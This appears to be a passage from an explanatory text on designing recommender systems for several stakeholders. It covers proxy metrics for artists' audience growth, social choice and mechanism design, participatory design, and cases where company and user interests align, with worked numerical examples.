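One of their worked scenarios concerns musicians who want a streaming service to help them build an audience. A recommender can fail them by suggesting their songs to people who dislike the style, or by suggesting them only to existing fans. Real audience growth takes a long time to show, so Burke and colleagues construct a short-term proxy. An artist's audience is everyone who played the artist's songs more than a set number of times in, say, the past month. The metric is

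audience-building score = people outside the audience who finished a recommended song / size of the audience.

If a new artist has 200 regular listeners and recommendations bring 50 new people who listen to a song to the end, the artist's score is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A star with 2 million regular listeners and 100,000 new listeners who do the same scores only 0.05. Dividing by audience size keeps the star's large numbers from hiding what happens to smaller artists.

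Burke and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that the audience is growing. The score can even rise because the audience shrinks. For example, if the newcomer loses half of the 200 regular listeners and still reaches 50 new people, the score doubles to 0.5. Former fans who drop below the threshold also count as outsiders, so the service could get credit for reaching the same people repeatedly. Musicians who know the formula also have a reason to release shorter songs, which more people will finish. The service could reduce these problems by also reporting the audience's size and counting only people who had never been in it.

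Some interests are better treated as constraints than as weights. In a recruitment scenario, the law requires that qualified people from different groups be equally likely to be contacted. If recruiters contact 30 of 100 qualified men, they should contact about 24 of 80 qualified women. A company cannot make up for breaking this law by giving recruiters a faster search. The metric does not define who counts as qualified, and that decision may itself be a source of bias.

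#### Combining the metrics

Burke and colleagues describe four ways to turn many metrics into one judgment. Designers can set weights or set constraints, as in the example. They can measure how far each design is from the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other design beats for every stakeholder. Or they can show pairs of results to experts, ask which is better overall, and train a model on the answers.

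The frontier doesn't help to choose between designs A, B and C, because all three are on it. It is more useful for eliminating bad designs from a long list. The model trained on experts' judgments does produce a winner, but the choice of experts implicitly sets the weights, since a panel of investors would train a different model than a panel of songwriters.

The framework's main practical weakness is a lack of data. Burke and colleagues note that the usual research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers, so researchers cannot calculate, for instance, how a design divides revenue between artists. The scenarios in their paper are hypothetical. The framework is most useful for checking which stakeholders have been left out, and a company can use it that way even if it never combines the metrics.

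### Modelling how people will respond

A score can be wrong because people react to the design. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that a recommender can serve its users well over time only if it accounts for everyone's incentives. In their example, a platform has eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and any creator who reaches fewer than four users leaves. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves, and that creator's three fans have only the first to watch.

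Suppose a platform has two creators and eight users, five who prefer the first creator and three who prefer the second. One of the five likes both almost equally. If the platform shows this user the second creator, each creator reaches four users, which is enough for both to stay. This user values the first creator at 0.6 and the second at 0.5. The other seven value their favourite at 0.9, and the three who prefer the second creator value the first at 0.2.

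| Total value to users | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| The undecided user gets the second creator | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Giving up 0.1 in the first round brings a gain of 2 in every later round. This is a much better trade-off than in De Pasquale and colleagues' example, where users lost slightly more than they gained from keeping the niche creator. It is better because some users here hardly mind the loss. But a creator will leave as soon as any one of these eight users stays away.

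#### Social choice

To decide when such a sacrifice is worthwhile, the platform needs a social choice function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for each party. The four rules for designs A, B and C are simple examples. Boutilier and colleagues think that writing down such a function would force designers to state which trade-offs they accept, instead of leaving them to chance.

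The theory cannot identify the right formula. Boutilier and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable.

A majority vote can fail to settle the choice, as the three designs show. The company ranks them A, B, C, users rank them B, C, A, and producers rank them C, A, B. If these three parties vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Whichever design they pick, a majority would prefer another. Giving society a vote removes this cycle but leaves B and C tied.

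Arrow's result means that any method of combining rankings will give an unreasonable outcome for some set of preferences, though it does not make every choice arbitrary. Adding up scores avoids circular preferences, but it requires comparing scores between parties, which rankings were supposed to avoid.

Some of society's interests do not appear in any individual's score. Public debate may suffer if two groups never see each other's views on an important political question, even if every user is content. A similar split in music, where one group hears only electronic music and another hears only folk, needs no intervention. Boutilier and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for harmful splits to the formula, but someone must again decide how large the penalty should be.

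#### Honest reports

A formula also depends on truthful information. Suppose a regulator asks each party to score the designs and adds up the scores. If everyone is honest, C wins. But if the company exaggerates how bad B and C are, reporting 10, 0 and 0 for A, B and C instead of 10, 8 and 6, A wins with 22 points to C's 21 and B's 17.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good overall result, often by making honesty their best policy. Payments make this easier. In an advertising auction, for example, a bidder who overstates what an ad slot is worth to them may have to pay too much for it. Feeds usually charge creators nothing for a recommendation, so creators lose little by exaggerating. Boutilier and colleagues conclude from a second theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, that no mechanism can get everyone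 to be truthful except in fairly simple cases.

If a platform asked creators how large an audience they needed to stay, they would have a reason to exaggerate. But the platform might drop a creator who exaggerated too much. If the first creator in the example asks for four users and the second for five, the platform cannot satisfy both with eight users, and it may drop the one who asks for more.

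Creators can also hold out for a better deal. Suppose a platform sees two creators competing for the same viewers and suggests that one change subject. That creator may refuse, hoping the platform will ask the other instead. Boutilier and colleagues expect much less of this behavior from users, who mostly pick what they like.

Their approach explains why a design that looks best today may leave users worse off later, but it would be hard to carry out in full. The platform would need to know creators' costs, skills and plans, and what users will value over several years. Most platforms currently use proxies, such as return visits, even for what users value. Boutilier and colleagues call for simulations that would let designers see what each formula leads to. Ionescu and colleagues hope their diagrams will become the basis for a shared simulator that researchers from different fields could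 help build.

### Designing with the people affected

In both approaches, experts usually choose the formula. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, argue that users, producers and others affected should share that power. They use the word "stakeholder" because it is familiar, but object that it obscures differences in power. In the example, the company and society each have a column, but only the company can launch a design.

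The history of the word "stakeholder" supports the objection. According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, it seems to date from the early 1960s, as a play on "stockholder", to show that people other than shareholders have a stake in a company's decisions. Unlike most other stakeholders, though, shareholders can vote.

Participatory design grew out of the Scandinavian labour movement, where trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the technology they used. Ekstrand and colleagues describe four levels of participation:

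| Level | What people outside the design team can do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when designers ask |
| Involvement | Contribute to some decisions |
| Participation | Guide the process and help set its agenda |
| Co-production | Have an equal say in the goals and the result |

With co-production, users and producers would help decide which data a recommender uses, how to measure success and whether test results justify a launch. Giving people control of their own feeds gives them less say than this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested sliders that let users reorder posts, but the researchers chose which values the sliders covered.

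Many projects limit participation to a single workshop where people comment on ideas the designers already have. Critics call this "participation-washing" because a company can use it to make its own decision look like a shared one. A simple check is whether the participants could have stopped the launch.

Researchers asked employees of Kiva, a website through which people make small loans, what would make its recommendations fair. The employees, whose jobs brought them into contact with different groups, gave a wide range of answers. One round of interviews is not enough, because designers then have to turn the answers into formulas and may lose something important in doing so. In a later project on social media and dating sites, researchers took their formulas back to focus groups and encouraged the participants to write their own.

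A panel of users, musicians and company staff would still have conflicting interests and would have to choose between A, B and C. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that participants could agree on a hierarchy of goals. If the panel decided that society must get at least 5 and that users come next, it would choose B, but if it put producers next, it would choose C. The order matters as much as any set of weights, but the people affected would have chosen that order themselves.

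Participatory design is harder on large platforms because no panel can represent billions of users, and even specialists struggle to interpret some of the metrics. Ekstrand and colleagues expect it to start with small systems, such as a recommender for a group of artists, and to shape larger ones gradually. A large platform could start by asking people a narrower question, such as which harms should have a fixed limit. People can answer that from their own experience, but the platform would still need experiments to estimate whether a design stays within the limit.

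### Who decides in practice

At present the company usually decides. Burke and colleagues leave the question of who should have a say to future research, but note that corporate structures often settle it in practice. They cite interviews in which practitioners said they had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. As a rare example of a company being open about its priorities, they quote Spotify's statement that it puts listeners' satisfaction first but that commercial considerations, such as what content costs, may influence recommendations.

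The company therefore writes the rule and is also one of the parties. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge in *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of their paper, that this can create a conflict, and suggest that the formula may need constraints on the platform's own policy.

Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a safety change at the expense of "meaningful social interactions", one of the company's own metrics. In effect, he reversed the constraint in the example by setting a minimum for that metric and letting safety improve only as far as the minimum allowed.

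Other parties can limit the company's choice. Legislators can impose duties and courts can award damages. Users and producers can leave, but this is a weak threat if their friends or customers are all on the same platform. Outsiders can also use a company's decision to infer how much weight it gives its own interests. If the company knows the scores in the example, gives the other three parties equal weight and still launches A, it must be giving itself more than 45% of the weight. A regulator could ask the company to justify that figure.

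### When goals align

Stakeholders' interests overlap more than a single table of scores suggests, because each party depends on the others staying. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) uses the example of a hotel-booking site. Guests want a suitable room at a good price, owners want guests to see their hotels, and the site earns more commission from expensive rooms. Guests may stop trusting the site if it promotes those rooms too heavily, and owners may leave if it hides their hotels. A site that plans several years ahead therefore has a commercial reason to serve both groups.

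Burke and colleagues describe a simulation in which this limit can be measured. The recommender picks the most profitable items from those that a user would probably rate above a certain threshold. With a threshold of 4.9, too few items qualify for it to find profitable ones. It finds them with a threshold of 3.0, but users reject many of its suggestions. Profit is highest at 4.5. The company's interest in profit thus keeps it fairly close to what users want, though users would probably be a little happier with a higher threshold.

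Experiments with real customers also suggest that the conflict can be small. Jannach and Abdollahpouri report a randomized trial in which a company sent personalised newsletters for nine weeks. Recommendations that took profit into account earned more than ones that did not, with no loss of trust. In a separate study of film recommendations, profit rose without a measurable drop in satisfaction. However, nine weeks may be too short for a loss of trust to appear, and neither result covers producers or society.

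These studies started from the company's interests and checked that users did not suffer. Other changes were intended to help users or society and had little effect on how much people used the platform. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, and the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed daily use only slightly. Companies should look for changes like these first, because they require little agreement about how much weight to give each stakeholder's interests.

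Giving creators better information could help both them and users. A creator whose videos do badly often can't tell whether nobody wants the subject, the videos are poor or too many others make the same thing. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the platform usually can. If it told creators which subjects had too few videos, they would waste less work and users would have more to watch. The platform would have to avoid sending every creator to the same subject, and to protect its information about individual users and rival creators.

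A company can also keep looking for better designs before settling which rule to use. Suppose its engineers find a design D that scores 9 for the company and 7 for each of the others. D is at least as good as B for everyone, so B can be ruled out. The company would still prefer A, and producers would still prefer C. But D wins under all four rules, with a total of 30, a weighted score of 8.0, a company score of 9 within the limit for society, and a lowest score of 7. Compared with A, D scores 1 point lower for the company and 5 points higher for society.
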